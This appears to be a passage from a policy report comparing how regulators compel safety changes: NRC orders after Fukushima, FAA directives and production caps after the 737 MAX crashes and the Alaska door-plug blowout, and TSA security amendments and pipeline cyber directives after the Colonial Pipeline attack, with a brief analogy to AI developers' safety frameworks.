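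The fuel pool gauges were harder to justify. During the accident, nobody could tell how much water was left in the reactor 4 pool, which held a full core of used fuel. Responders feared it had boiled dry, so they used helicopters and water cannons to refill the pools even though they had other urgent work. Later analysis found that the water had never dropped below the top of the fuel. Ostendorff concluded that the lack of gauges had not caused any release of radiation and so was not a matter of adequate protection. The staff had not shown that the gauges would pass the cost test either.

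The commissioners therefore exempted the order from the backfit rule. NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) cited the unprecedented accident, broad support for quick action and Congress's wish for speed. The NRC also admitted that it did not yet have enough information for a full backfit analysis. According to Ostendorff, the agency had officially exempted itself in this way only once before, for a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes into new reactors. The gauges were probably a sensible purchase, but the order showed that the commissioners can set aside the cost test protecting owners if they decide an accident was extraordinary enough.

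A plant's owner can use a hearing to challenge an NRC order that goes too far, but people who think an order does not go far enough have to petition the agency or persuade it to write a rule. Pilgrim Watch (2012), a citizens' group near the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, asked for a hearing because it thought the gauge order was too weak. An NRC licensing board refused the request in July 2012. The only issue at such a hearing is whether the NRC should uphold the order, a limit the D.C. Circuit accepted in a 1983 case about the same plant.

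### Ordering the vents twice

The vents were the change most closely connected to the accident. The damaged Japanese reactors had a small containment, called Mark I, which many American reactors also have. When the core overheats, pressure in such a containment rises quickly, and operators must release it before low-pressure pumps can get water in. Within an hour of losing power at the first reactor, operators at Fukushima were considering venting. But the valves needed electricity and compressed air, and radiation kept people from reaching them. The delay contributed to the core damage and the hydrogen explosions.

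American plants with Mark I containments had installed strengthened vents after an NRC letter in 1989. The letter did not legally require the vents, and NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) noted that their reliability varied widely. Plants with the slightly larger Mark II containment were not required to have them either. The 2012 order covered both types, a total of 31 reactors according to *US Orders Additional Improvements To BWR Containment Venting Systems* (Dalton, 2013).

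The NRC issued the order before deciding whether the vents must work after a core has melted, or whether they need filters to catch radioactive material. Staff expected the commissioners to decide after receiving a staff paper in July 2012, which would leave owners time to revise their plans before the deadline of 28 February 2013. *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0025* urged a decision that summer so that owners could go ahead without fear of new requirements. But the staff paper came in November, and the commissioners did not decide until 19 March 2013, nearly three weeks after owners had submitted their plans.

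The NRC required vents that work in a severe accident but did not require filters. Its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) replaced the 2012 requirements with more extensive ones. It justified the basic vent as necessary for adequate protection. The extra strength needed to survive a melted core had to pass the cost test, and the NRC relied partly on factors it could not express in money, such as uncertainty about how severe accidents develop and the high chance that these containments would fail in one. The last deadline moved from the end of 2016 to the middle of 2019, more than eight years after the Fukushima accident. The agency sent the question of filters to a separate rulemaking, which it abandoned in 2015.

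The NRC's early order for vents got the owners started on fixing a known weakness, but it also made them plan for vent requirements that the agency soon replaced.

### Requests for information and the 2019 rule

On the day of the orders, the NRC also sent owners formal requests for information. It asked them to inspect their flood and earthquake defences and to recalculate how large those hazards could be, using current science. Owners only have to answer such letters, so Jaczko objected that the agency would need a second step to get anything built. Under the letters' schedule, some earthquake risk studies would not be complete until 2019. Jaczko worried that this resembled Fukushima, where nobody had acted on evidence of a bigger hazard than the plant was designed for.

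An example from Arkansas supports part of this complaint. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility*, workers at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant inspected its flood defences and reported in November 2012 that they had found no major deficiencies. Four months later a crew dropped a 550-ton generator part, which broke pipes, and water ran through openings that should not have been there. A second inspection found dozens of faults in the flood protection. An order to repair any faults would not have helped while the workers were missing them, so the plant needed somebody else to check its defences.

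By then the NRC was drafting a rule to make the 2012 orders permanent and apply them to future plants. The staff's draft final version, also titled *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, went further than the orders. It would have required an "integrated response capability", meaning that a plant's emergency procedures must work together and be supported by staff, training and drills. Owners would also have had to prepare for the recalculated flood and earthquake hazards.

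On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a much narrower rule by three votes to two. It kept the requirements from the orders on power and pool gauges but dropped most of the additions. Plants must protect portable equipment only against natural events no larger than those assumed in their original design.

The majority thought the NRC could deal with the new hazard estimates plant by plant and order further changes where necessary. The backfit rule gave opponents of the larger version another argument. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* records an objection to a proposed requirement on estimating radiation doses. The commenter argued that a plant that obeys current regulations is presumed safe enough, that only significant new information or a gap in the rules can overcome that presumption, and that companies were already voluntarily doing much of what was proposed.

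The two dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that plants would have to be ready only for floods and earthquakes estimated decades ago. It is hard to argue against them that there was no new information, since the NRC had recalculated the hazards in a review it began because of Fukushima. The majority's case-by-case method was reasonable, because a larger estimated flood may matter a great deal at one site and hardly at all at another. But it relied on the agency to follow up each case, with no general duty that would apply if the agency did not.

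The NRC estimated that the final rule would cost the whole industry $7.2 million, or about $110,000 per site, because plants had already done nearly everything it required. An earlier version, which would have required owners to address the new hazards, had an estimated one-time cost of about $128 million. Plants had already spent far more than that on complying with the orders. The rule took effect on 9 September 2019, seven and a half years after the orders it replaced.

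### Japan's standards for existing reactors

Japan's regulator had lacked a clear legal power to apply new safety standards to reactors it had already licensed. In June 2012 the Japanese parliament changed the law to require existing reactors to meet new standards, and it set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority to enforce them. The standards came into force in July 2013. Each reactor had to pass a review against them before it could restart, so an owner that delayed went without the income from its plant. In the United States, owners kept their reactors running while they did the work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to justify each new requirement.

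One Japanese requirement resembles B.5.b. Owners must build a separate backup facility at each plant, from which staff could cool the reactor if terrorists attacked the plant, for example with an aircraft. Owners originally had five years from July 2013. The regulator later extended the deadline to five years after the approval of each reactor's detailed construction plan. For the first reactor at Kyushu Electric's Sendai plant, the new deadline was 17 March 2020.

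In April 2019 Kyushu Electric and two other companies told the regulator that their construction was running late. The regulator refused another extension and warned that reactors without the facility would have to stop. Kyushu Electric shut down Sendai 1 on 16 March 2020, a day before the deadline, and restarted it in November after finishing the facility. There had been no accident at Sendai and no sign that the reactor had become more dangerous. The regulator used the threat of a halt order to enforce a construction deadline. It had already moved the deadline once, so the shutdown also showed other owners that it would not keep doing so. The American orders allow a senior NRC official to relax any condition for good cause, which helps an owner with a genuine construction problem but puts less pressure on one that started late.

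### Acting on somebody else's accident

Learning from another operator's accident is less damaging than learning from one's own, but it is harder to show that the lesson applies. The NRC could make a strong case for the vents because American plants had the same containment as Fukushima and similar valves. For the wider power order, it had to argue from a sequence of events that it considered unlikely in the United States. Because the accident happened abroad, the NRC had time to consult the industry, which probably made the requirements more workable. This may also explain why the agency settled for long deadlines and why support for the additional measures had weakened by 2019.

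American officials described the security order's B.5.b measures in confidence to Japan's former nuclear regulator, which did not pass them on to plant owners. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the plant had adopted them. That may be too optimistic, because the tsunami struck several reactors at once and could also have swept away portable pumps. But spare batteries and practice in opening valves by hand would have helped with the problems the operators faced.

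## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and the door-plug accident

The NRC gives its orders to the company that runs the nuclear plant. In aviation, an airline runs the aircraft, but the manufacturer knows the design best and controls the factory. The FAA can therefore get a change made either by issuing a binding instruction to everyone who operates a type of aircraft or by withholding an approval that the manufacturer needs. It used both methods between 2018 and 2026, after a design flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes and a mistake in Boeing's factory caused a third accident.

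### Directives, emergency orders and the safety board

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding FAA instruction to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. The regulation, eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, requires the FAA to find that the unsafe condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA can issue a directive without finding that anyone broke a rule or waiting for an accident.

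An FAA airworthiness directive can require an inspection, a repair or a limit on how pilots use the aircraft. Whoever operates the aircraft must comply, and each flight that violates the directive is a separate offense. The manufacturer often writes the repair instructions, and the FAA makes them compulsory. An airline may propose another method or deadline, but an FAA manager must approve it first.

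Directives are legally rules, so the FAA normally has to invite public comment unless it finds good cause to skip that step. It can act faster under 49 USC 46105 if its administrator believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The administrator can then issue rules or orders without notice and without following the Administrative Procedure Act's usual steps, but the FAA must immediately begin a formal proceeding on the matter. Anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

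The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order any of this. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. Because the board is separate from the FAA, it is free to criticize FAA approvals that may have contributed to an accident. But full investigations often take a year or more, so the FAA usually has to act before it has the board's conclusions. Both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations and the board assisted them.

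### Lion Air and the directive of November 2018

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA had approved the model only in March 2017. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high, which triggered MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that adjusts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

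MCAS could push the plane's nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. It relied on a single sensor. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed.

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the false readings. The next day, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that made essentially the same advice compulsory. Airlines had three days to add it to the flight manual. If the tail moved on its own and pilots saw any of several listed symptoms, they had to follow an existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", which includes switching off the motor that moves the tail. The directive required no change to the aircraft.

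It also did not mention MCAS. FAA engineers had named the system in a draft, but a manager had them remove it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to regain control before working out the cause.

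Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the listed symptoms did not clearly identify an MCAS failure, which looked quite different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The directive also required no training. Dickson's point about confusion is reasonable for the first few seconds of an emergency, but pilots could have learned about the system on the ground. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

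### The December risk estimate

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated the danger of leaving MCAS as it was. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, the calculation was:

expected crashes = flights by the whole fleet × chance of a false sensor reading × chance that the crew fails to recover

The engineers assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail, yet they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The deaths included five people on the ground for every hundred on board, which implies about 180 people on each aircraft. The prediction amounted to about one crash every two years if the fleet's life was 30 years, as the committee's staff put it, or every three years if it was about 45, as Good Morning America reported.

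The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019. A rough calculation shows why this might have looked acceptable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the fleet would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600. About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months to July would accumulate roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was

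200 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.02, or about 2%.

This result depends heavily on the guess that 99% of crews would recover from the fault. By December, two crews had faced it in flight. One had crashed, and the other, flying the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before, had recovered with a third pilot in the cockpit. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise fiftyfold, to about one. The two cases gave the engineers little reason to assume 99% success, although two are too few to establish a rate and the directive should have improved the odds.

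The FAA later said it had used the estimate to validate its directive (Roll Call, 2019). Engineers presented the estimate to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on 11 December. A year later, the agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

In 2022 a National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving the method, according to The Columbian. In 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had not updated its guidance on these assessments in over a decade, HSToday reported.

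### Ethiopian Airlines and the grounding

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The crew switched off the tail motor, as the directive required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The American safety board later argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including controlling the aircraft's speed. But the directive was a weak remedy because it depended on two startled pilots carrying out several steps correctly within seconds.

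China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX by 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called an urgent meeting with FAA officials and showed them that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage indicated that the wing flaps were up, the setting in which MCAS operates. Bahrami went straight to Elwell and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued an emergency order grounding it that afternoon.

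According to Airliner Watch's (2023) summary of the inspector general's findings, FAA officials received some flight data on 11 March but struggled to compare it with the Lion Air data, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not have been the cause. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reported the inspector general's conclusion that officials had waited for better data and had not overruled staff who wanted a grounding.

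In March 2019 the FAA already knew of an uncorrected flaw that had helped to destroy one new aircraft, and its own engineers expected more crashes. Waiting for data protects airlines from groundings based on rumour, but here it would have made more sense to ask for evidence that the second crash was different. Other regulators had no better data but stopped flights anyway. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such urgent decisions, and the agency agreed.

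### Who had the missing information

The FAA recognized the main technical problem early. Dickson told Congress that the FAA had already decided Boeing would have to redesign MCAS when it issued the November directive. The directive was a temporary measure that relied on pilots, and the FAA knew too little about how they would cope.

The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing staff noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company later told the committee that it could find no record of having told the FAA.

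Boeing had also known since August 2017 that an alert about conflicting sensor readings did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not inform the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The November directive listed this alert among the symptoms of trouble, "if the option is installed", but crews on most of the aircraft would never have seen it.

In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to act more strongly and in more situations. Boeing submitted no certification documents explaining the change and presented MCAS as a modification of an older system, so the FAA did not emphasize it in its review, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.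 A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

The FAA already had some of the information. Its test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided on training did not. The FAA only began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, two months after the directive. A February draft found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

The FAA was therefore relying on a company with strong reasons to play down the problem. One of Boeing's main commercial aims for the 737 MAX was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and as late as January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS only from written material. When the FAA issued the directive, it could have required Boeing to hand over all its tests of pilots' reactions. This would have taken little effort and might have revealed the ten-second result before the second crash.

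### The terms of return

The March 2019 grounding halted flights but did not specify a repair. Boeing and the FAA spent the next 20 months working one out. The FAA published a proposed directive for public comment in August 2020, then issued the final version and lifted the grounding on 18 November.

The main change was new flight-control software. MCAS would compare the two sensors, stay off if they disagreed, and activate only once per event. Pilots could always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Before carrying passengers again, airlines also had to get the sensor alert working, adopt revised checklists, test the sensors and make a test flight. The FAA separately required simulator training, which it enforced by approving each airline's training programme.

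The FAA's directive also required separating some wires that ran too close together, a problem unrelated to the crashes that could in rare cases cause pilots to lose control of the tail. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, but the FAA refused. While the fleet was grounded, the agency could insist on correcting a remote danger that it might otherwise have argued about with Boeing for years.

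FAA staff checked the design changes themselves, although they normally delegated much of this work to Boeing employees. But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This was a serious criticism because the FAA had misjudged pilots' reaction times in 2018. The new software made reaction times less important, however, because one faulty sensor could no longer set off MCAS.

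### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. The crew landed safely and nobody died. Safety board investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

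Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug so that a supplier's staff could repair some rivets. Nobody replaced the bolts afterwards, and because nobody had recorded the opening, inspectors did not know to check the plug. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers in removing parts. It also criticized the FAA for ineffective audits and enforcement.

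The day after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them using an FAA-approved method, but the agency had not yet approved one. Airlines soon found loose bolts on other aircraft. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection and maintenance process, and airlines began flying the aircraft again within days.

The directive dealt well with the door plugs, but it could not change how Boeing's workers kept records. A directive corrects an unsafe condition in a product and binds its operators, so this one made Alaska and other airlines inspect 171 aircraft. Boeing's workers could still forget to record the removal of some other part on the next aircraft.

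### The production cap and the improvement plan

The FAA used its control over production to pressure Boeing. On 24 January it told the company it would not approve any expansion of 737 MAX production, which in effect capped output at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing needed to build more aircraft to pay down its debts and compete with Airbus.

The cap had little effect on output in 2024. Boeing had already slowed its production lines after the accident and was building well under 38 planes a month, and a strike stopped the lines for seven weeks that autumn. The cap mattered because Boeing knew it could not raise production above that rate without satisfying the FAA.

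FAA inspectors then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the 737's fuselage. They found problems in how the companies controlled manufacturing steps, handled and stored parts, and checked finished work. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product audits, according to a presentation that The New York Times obtained.

On 28 February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting its quality problems. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May, promising more training, simpler work instructions, closer checks on suppliers, and less reliance on doing work out of sequence, a practice that makes mistakes easier to miss. Boeing and the FAA also agreed to track six measures, including employees' proficiency, shortages of parts from suppliers and the hours spent on rework.

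No directive required any of these changes. The FAA set the deadline and the general aim, and Boeing worked out the details. This was sensible because the FAA did not know the factory well enough to rewrite its work instructions. But the agency had to judge whether the plan was working, and its record of overseeing factories was poor.

In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations for improving the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production. FAA policy required only 18 audits a year across Boeing and all its suppliers (Anchorage Daily News, 2024), which the inspector general called inadequate for such a large and complex manufacturer. The FAA exceeded that minimum from 2021 to 2023, just before the accident, so more audits of the same kind might not have caught the fault. The agency had also not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system was effective.

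### Easing the restrictions

The FAA relaxed its limit on Boeing's 737 MAX production in steps. In October 2025 it allowed Boeing to build 42 aircraft a month. In May 2026 it supported an increase to 47, after what AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* calls a "capstone review". Boeing had tested its production system at the higher rate before the review. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, planned further increases of five aircraft a month, about six months apart.

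Ortberg also said that Boeing could not build 57 planes a month at its main 737 factory with its current safety and quality processes, although it had once hoped to. Boeing was opening another production line elsewhere in Washington State. This suggests that the safety and quality changes had affected Boeing's production plans, though it had wanted the extra line since 2023, before the accident.

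The last step in producing a new aircraft is issuing its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing employees issued these certificates on the FAA's behalf until the agency took the job back, in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA staff issued them in alternate weeks. The quality findings were similar whoever issued them, so the FAA (2026) returned all of the work to Boeing on 20 July.

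Alternating the weeks was a simple and useful test because the results should have differed if Boeing's staff had been passing aircraft that FAA inspectors would have stopped. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and the comparison could not detect faults that both groups missed.

The FAA was also withholding approval of two new versions of the 737 MAX. It approved the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, after requiring new flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned system for keeping ice off the engines. Some of these changes answered recommendations from the safety board, so the FAA's conditions for approval made that advice binding. The FAA cleared the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, as OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported.

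### Directives and approvals compared

The FAA used both methods on a fault in the engine anti-ice system, so they can be compared directly. If pilots left the system on in dry air, it could overheat the engine inlet, which might then break apart. In 2023 the FAA issued a directive for aircraft already in service, limiting use in dry air to five minutes. As in November 2018, the FAA was relying on pilots to remember an instruction. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service with the same flaw, but withdrew the request after the door-plug accident. The FAA then withheld approval of the MAX 7 until it had a redesigned system.

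| | Airworthiness directive | Withheld approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Everyone who operates the type | The manufacturer |
| What the FAA must find | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the design | That the manufacturer has not yet met the conditions for approval |
| How exact the change is | Specific steps, or an alternative that the FAA accepts | Whatever the FAA and the manufacturer work out |
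| How fast it works | Within days in an emergency | Over months or years |
| How it ends | The operator completes the work, or the FAA replaces or withdraws the directive | The FAA grants the approval |

A directive is much easier for outsiders to check. The FAA publishes its reasons and the required steps, and an airline can challenge them in court. The public saw only an outline of Boeing's improvement plan, and Boeing had little reason to sue an agency whose approval it would need for years. An agency could misuse this leverage to demand changes that it could never justify in a directive. It could also relax its conditions too early, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The Trump administration was promoting Boeing's sales in trade agreements while the FAA was deciding how many aircraft Boeing could build, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max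 production*. This was a clear conflict of interest, though there is no sign that it affected the FAA's decisions.

Withholding approval also works only while the company wants something the regulator must approve. Boeing had thousands of unfilled orders and two unapproved models, so the FAA could keep pressuring it for more than two years. The agency would have had much less influence over a manufacturer that was content with its current models and output.

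## Airline and pipeline security programmes amended by the TSA

Large airlines and airports in the United States must each write a security programme, get the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to approve it, and then follow it. If TSA later decides that the procedures are inadequate, it can amend the programme. An AI developer's safety framework is also a company's account of its own procedures, so TSA's power is probably the closest existing match to a power to change such a framework.

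An airline's programme describes how its staff screen passengers, baggage and cargo, control access to aircraft, train for their duties and respond to bomb threats. eCFR's *Aircraft Operator Security* lists 22 such items. The airline may show the programme only to people who need to know what is in it.

### Ordinary and emergency amendments

A company that wants to change its approved programme must normally ask 45 days ahead, and TSA agrees only if the new version keeps the required level of security. eCFR's *Approval and amendments*, the regulation for airports, also lets TSA start a change itself if "safety and the public interest require an amendment". TSA does not have to show that the airport broke a rule or had an incident.

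The ordinary procedure for amending an airport's security programme takes at least 60 days. A TSA official sends the airport the proposed amendment and allows at least 30 days for comments. If the official then adopts the amendment, it takes effect at least 30 days after the airport receives the decision. The airport can petition the head of TSA to reconsider, and a petition filed at least 15 days before the effective date puts the amendment on hold.

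TSA can skip these steps if the official finds an emergency that requires immediate action. The amendment then takes effect on the day the airport receives it, and TSA has to give only a "brief statement of the reasons and findings". The airport may still petition, but it must comply in the meantime. The regulation for airlines sets out almost identical procedures.

### Security directives

An amendment changes the programme itself, whereas a security directive adds compulsory measures alongside it. TSA's 2012 internal policy, *SSP, SSP Change, Security Program Amendment, SD, and EA Issuance*, reserves aviation directives for a specific threat or a threat assessment, not routine concerns. Officials must give each directive an expiry date. They also set an internal "sunset date", by which TSA must cancel the directive or turn it into an ordinary programme change.

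On 25 December 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. Within a day, TSA issued a directive ordering airlines flying to the United States to search passengers by hand at the gate and keep them seated for the last hour of the flight. Airlines could do both from their next departure. The gate searches were a sensible response to a bomb that had passed through screening, but the seating rule was aimed at the timing of one failed attack, and another bomber could have acted earlier. Within days, TSA let captains decide whether to apply the seating rule.

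TSA issues aviation directives under its own regulations. Congress gave the agency a separate emergency power, covering every form of transport, in 49 USC 114(l)(2) (U.S. Code, *Transportation Security Administration*). If the head of TSA determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security", TSA must issue it without public comment or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

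Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. Under the U.S. Code, the board has 30 days to decide. Its members are the secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and the Treasury, along with other senior officials or their deputies. The board can stop TSA from acting hastily, but its members all serve the same president, so they are unlikely to block something the White House wants.

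| | Ordinary amendment | Emergency amendment | Directive under 49 USC 114(l)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can bind | Airlines and airports with an approved programme | The same | Operators in any form of transport |
| What TSA must find | Safety and the public interest require the change | An emergency requires immediate action | Transportation security requires an immediate directive |
| Earliest effect | 60 days after TSA proposes it | The day the operator receives it | Immediately |
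| Time limit | None | None in the regulation | 90 days unless the board ratifies it |

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, found that criminals had put ransomware on its business computers. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline for six days as a precaution, although the attack had not hit the equipment that runs pumps and valves. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many filling stations on the East Coast ran short of fuel.

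The TSA had no security programme for Colonial Pipeline that it could amend, because it had relied on voluntary guidelines for the almost twenty years it had been responsible for pipeline security. It therefore used its emergency power to issue directives to the owners of about 100 pipeline systems and gas facilities that it considered critical.

The first directive took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, pipeline companies had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also part of DHS. They also had to name a coordinator available at any time, compare their practices with existing guidance, and plan how to close any gaps. They had 30 days to report the results, according to TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements* (2021).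 The oversight board ratified the directive on 3 July, about a week after the board's 30-day deadline.

Companies generally accepted these modest demands, which required them to give TSA information but to make few specific changes. TSA soon used what it learned to issue a second, much more detailed directive on 19 July.

### Complaints about the second directive

The second directive required companies to protect their computers in specific ways, often by exact deadlines. Dragos' *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022) describes a requirement that gave companies 120 days to reset every password in the equipment that controls the pipelines. Dragos has an interest in the subject because it sells security services to pipeline companies, but the paper reproduces much of the text of a slightly revised version of the directive from December 2021.

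That version required weekly antivirus scans. Companies had to install the most urgent software patches on business computers within 15 days. Supervisors had to talk to each person with a powerful account and confirm that they still needed it, then check again at least every 90 days.

Changing passwords and installing patches are ordinary good practice in an office, where an administrator can reset a password or restart a computer overnight. A pipeline's control equipment runs continuously, and some of it is too old to accept a new password. A faulty patch could stop a pump or hide a dangerous rise in pressure. Companies therefore test changes carefully and make them during planned shutdowns, which often come after a government deadline.

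The directive was also secret, like the security measures in the NRC's 2002 order to nuclear plants. Companies, some with only about a dozen employees, could get copies but could not freely share them with the contractors and equipment suppliers whose help they needed.

The TSA let companies propose other measures where a requirement was technically impossible. But so many requests needed individual review that the agency struggled to handle them, according to a joint industry letter (GPA Midstream, 2022). The December 2021 revision gave companies more flexibility, as DHS noted, but kept most of the detailed instructions.

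The industry's complaint about passwords was strong, even though the industry had an obvious interest in looser rules. TSA had applied a remedy designed for office computers to machines that work differently, and a company that followed it literally could have made its pipeline less safe. TSA did have good reason to hurry, because an attack had just cut off a major fuel supply.

### The rewrite of July 2022

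TSA spent the following year working with pipeline companies on a new version. TSA (2022) announced this "performance-based" version on 21 July, and it took effect six days later. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) attributes the change to industry feedback that many of the earlier requirements were unworkable.

Each company now had to identify its critical computer systems and write a plan for protecting them. The plan had to separate the office network from the control network, limit access, monitor continuously for intruders and deal with unpatched software. The TSA had to approve the plan, and the company then had to follow it.

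The password requirement shows how much the text changed:

| | December 2021 version | July 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords on control equipment | "mandatory password reset(s) of all equipment within operational technology systems" | "A schedule for memorized secret authenticator resets" |
| Equipment whose passwords will not be reset | Use an alternative that TSA has approved, or plan to replace the equipment | Explain what other protection it will have, and by when |

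("Operational technology" is the control equipment, and a "memorized secret authenticator" is a password.)

Suppose a pumping station has an old controller that the company can reset only by stopping the pump. Under the December version, the company had to reset it anyway, persuade TSA to accept another measure, or set a date for replacing it. Under the July version, it could schedule the reset for the next planned shutdown and block outside connections to the controller until then. It would describe both steps in its plan.

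The TSA also dropped its fixed deadlines for patches. A company could rank patches by risk and set its own timetable, but it had to give priority to weaknesses that CISA knew attackers were using. If it could not install a patch on control equipment without seriously disrupting the pipeline, it had to say how else it would reduce the risk.

The rewrite made compliance harder for TSA to check, as with the NRC's looser instructions after Three Mile Island. To approve a plan, TSA needs people who can judge whether the company's reasons for not changing a password make sense.

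GPA Midstream doubted that TSA could review nearly 100 plans in a reasonable time. It proposed that companies certify their own plans and that TSA audit them afterwards, as the federal pipeline safety regulator already did. It also feared that needing approval for each later change would slow improvements, which cybersecurity often needs at short notice. TSA kept advance approval but extended the deadline for submitting plans from the draft's 60 days to 90. The industry had asked for 120 to 180 days.

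It made sense for TSA to require prior approval of plans that replaced detailed rules, because companies could otherwise have promised very little. According to the law firm Bracewell (2022), each company had to keep following the old requirements, along with any alternatives TSA had accepted, until the agency approved its plan. This avoided a gap in protection during the review and gave companies that found the old rules unworkable a good reason to submit a plan TSA would accept.

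The rewrite kept one of the most useful requirements, that companies be able to isolate the control network if the office network was compromised. The earlier version also said explicitly that the control network must be able to keep running. Colonial had closed its pipeline because it could not be confident of this. The overall effect of the directives is hard to judge because companies' plans are confidential and a few years without another shutdown on that scale would prove little.

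### Four years of temporary orders

TSA renewed the second directive in July 2023, strengthening some requirements, and again in July 2024. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) dates the next version to 3 May 2025, almost four years after the Colonial attack. TSA also kept renewing the first directive with few changes, one of which, in May 2022, extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 12 to 24 hours.

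In November 2024 the TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways, which it had put under similar directives, and accepted public comments until February 2025. It had taken no further step towards a final rule by August 2025, according to a federal appeals court's decision that month, *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, published on FindLaw.

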